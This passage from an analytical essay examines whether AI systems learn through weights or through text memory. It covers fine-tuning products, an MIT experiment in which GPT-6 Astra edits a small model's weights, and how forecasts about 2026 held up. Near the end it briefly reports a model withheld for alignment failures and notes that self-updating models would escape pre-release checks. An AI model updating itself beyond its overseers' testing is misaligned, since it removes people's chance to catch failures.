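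Products that learn through their weights are more specialised. Cursor trains Composer on its users' work and gives them all the same checkpoint, so it can still process their requests in batches. Google's Vertex AI lets business customers adapt Gemini with LoRA, but they have to supply the data and start the training.

Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, comes closer to selling an automated fine-tuning loop. According to UA.News' *Trajectory raises $45M in Series A round*, which relays a November 2026 report by TechCrunch, a business connects an open model to its own applications and collects feedback on the results. Trajectory then uses that feedback to retrain the model. Lawyers, doctors and other specialists can define what counts as good work. Customers include Harvey and Rogo, whose models analyse contracts and evaluate companies. Trajectory itself claims that retraining brings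 these models closer to experienced lawyers and analysts. Investors valued the company at $300 million, and it has several competitors, including Thinking Machines Lab. Co-founder Michael Elabd says that keeping people involved in the training makes it safer than fully autonomous self-improvement.

Devotion AI Labs plans to combine the two routes in a way that would avoid the batching problem. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) reports that its "Conditioning Models" will continuously learn how an organisation works, including expertise that employees have never written down, and use this to refine each prompt before it reaches a leading model. The private learning stays in a separate system and the leading model remains shared, so a customer could change the leading model without starting again. The company says this will improve accuracy and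 use fewer tokens. These are still aims, as the company was only announcing its founding team in December 2026.

As of early December 2026, no major developer appears to have announced a general-purpose assistant that updates its weights from each customer's work. This is only moderate evidence, because a developer could do so without announcing it, or train on users' conversations when preparing the next release. Current products still fit the cost calculation well. They store what is particular to one customer as text, and mostly use weight updates for large groups of users with similar work or for businesses that can afford their own model.

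### An AI that edits another model's weights

In November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab at MIT reported a method they call weight-space programming. They had GPT-6 Astra directly edit the weights of a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B (Franzen, 2026, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*). Ordinary fine-tuning calculates each change from the model's errors on training examples, whereas Astra inspected the model, ran experiments and selected which weights to alter. If a model could write a lesson into another model's weights this way, a vendor might need far less training data for weight updates.

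Astra received practice questions, access to the weights through Python and a budget of 50 evaluation requests, each of which could cover hundreds of examples. It found that the small model tended to repeat itself and removed a direction associated with repetition from selected parts of the network. A direction here is a pattern in the model's vectors. If r is a vector of length 1 that represents the pattern, a standard way to remove it from the output of a matrix W is

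W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

For any input x, the amount of the pattern in the new output is rᵀW′x = rᵀWx − rᵀWx = 0, and the part of the output at right angles to r stays the same.

Astra's edit changed roughly 130,000 weights, about 0.016 per cent of the total. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, and the share of answers that reached the token limit fell from 93.0 to 33.1 per cent. The edited model also improved on school mathematics and on following instructions.

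Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports an independent re-run in which the unedited model scored between 44 and 52 per cent with its long "thinking" mode switched off, which is its default setting. Changing that one setting therefore worked about as well as Astra's 20.3-hour investigation, 4.7 hours of which Astra spent waiting for a service to recover. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely repeats itself, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent.

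Astra also examined another network's weights and worked out that the network played the video game Pong, and it wrote weights for a network that could play Go. But Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* notes that the examples are relatively simple and that the edited models are thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez of Oxford University thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training included earlier experiments by people.

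Astra repaired a fault but didn't store anything a model had learned on the job, so this wasn't continual learning. The relevant test would be to have Astra write the database lesson into the codebase assistant's weights, then check whether the assistant used it in the right places and whether the edit took less effort than adding a line to a file. If that worked, the patch might be small enough to keep one for each customer. For now, the experiment shows that a leading model can find a useful edit in a very small network when it has a clear test to work against.

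### How the forecasts have fared

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, as Transformer reported. Amodei had already said that the problem might be easier than it looked. Patel expected a solution to take longer than a few years. He and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, both saw the problem as a major obstacle.

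With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong if a satisfying solution means a general assistant that keeps absorbing new skills into its weights. It is easier to defend if notes count, since coding agents use them to carry lessons from one session to the next, and many people find these agents useful. But the best system in Continual Learning Bench achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain from experience, and Tech.eu's article describes the models that companies use as needing repeated guidance, like new employees. Neither source is conclusive, because the benchmark didn't include the newest models and Devotion is selling a product based on the article's claim. "Satisfying" is also vague enough that Douglas could reasonably disagree. On balance, the evidence is against him, though less strongly than it would be if only self-updating models counted.

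Others doubted that the question mattered so much. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought developers could get something indistinguishable from human learning just by continuing to scale their systems. Zvi thought models could transform the world even if they never learned continually. Since then, better models have made written memory more useful, which partly supports Lambert, but no published test shows an agent learning a job over several months as well as a person does. Developers are also still looking for other methods. For example, Google Research's *The sleep framework* proposes a new way for language models to retain knowledge.

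Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher, ran an informal Twitter poll about the first AI system that could take over a knowledge worker's job. Most respondents expected it to learn through a database of markdown files (text files with simple formatting) and retrieval. Current products are consistent with this, but nobody can check the prediction until such a system exists. The poll also sampled only people who saw it and chose to answer, so its results may not be representative. Even if the respondents are right about the first such system, a later one could learn mainly through its weights.

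### What could change developers' minds

Text may remain the leading form of AI memory partly because developers adopted it first. Engineers have built search tools, editors, version histories and ways for agents to share files, all designed for readable memories. They also read an agent's memories to debug it. A weight-based method would have to outperform text by enough to justify replacing these tools. Some safety researchers therefore want to improve text memory now, before anything else becomes standard.

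The argument is convincing against replacing text with weight updates, but much less so against using both. Cursor's customers kept their rule files when the company began retraining its model several times a day, and most of them probably didn't notice the change. Switching may also get easier as coding agents get better at rewriting tools. Convenience for engineers would slow a move away from text, but it probably wouldn't stop one if weight updates made agents much more capable.

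Developers might also make that move internally before customers see it, because several of the obstacles are smaller inside an AI company. Thousands of its agents could share one set of weights that changes every day, so batching would still work, and they would learn from the company's own projects instead of private customer data. The company could then sell tested snapshots. People who saw only the public products would conclude that AI systems learn mainly through text, even if the most valuable learning inside the company happened through weights. There is no public evidence that any developer already works this way with its leading model, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out if one did.

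Snapshots give a developer a chance to withhold a model before release. Zvi's newsletter reports that OpenAI pulled what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, and a day later released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol, which showed improvements in the company's alignment tests. A system that updated itself after deployment would not give the developer that chance unless the developer built a test into every update.

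Open-weight developers could put pressure on this arrangement. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it every night without asking the original developer, and companies such as Trajectory make that easier. Much of the commercial work on weight updates already involves open models, including the one Composer builds on. But the known examples so far specialise in one kind of work, and a company that wants its model to be good at contracts may be happy to stop updating it once it is. The pressure would come from an agent that kept improving across many kinds of work, and nobody appears to have released one.

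The distinction between learning through context and learning through weights may also fade as release cycles get shorter. If new models arrived every day or hour, as HunterJay imagines, the written memories might become denser until they resembled an abstract starting pattern that the program loads for each deployment. HunterJay's system of hourly weight updates would look much the same to a user. Shortening the release cycle from twelve weeks to one day would take between six and seven halvings.

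Releasing models more often isn't enough, however, if each one is trained on old data. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* recommends publishing one's documentation on the open web so that the next generation of models will train on it. The same commenter notes that Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model early in 2026, had a knowledge cutoff of May 2025. With a delay that long between cutoff and release, even a model released daily would lack information about last week's changes to a codebase. The delay would have to shrink too, and private information would still have to reach the model some other way.

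Testing may limit how quickly updated weights can reach customers. Cursor can fit its tests into a five-hour cycle because Composer does only one kind of work. The developer of a general assistant has to test many more abilities, including dangerous ones that ordinary use wouldn't reveal, and some of those tests depend on people outside the company. If they take two weeks, the developer can release a new model every day only by testing each one less thoroughly or by releasing each one two weeks late.
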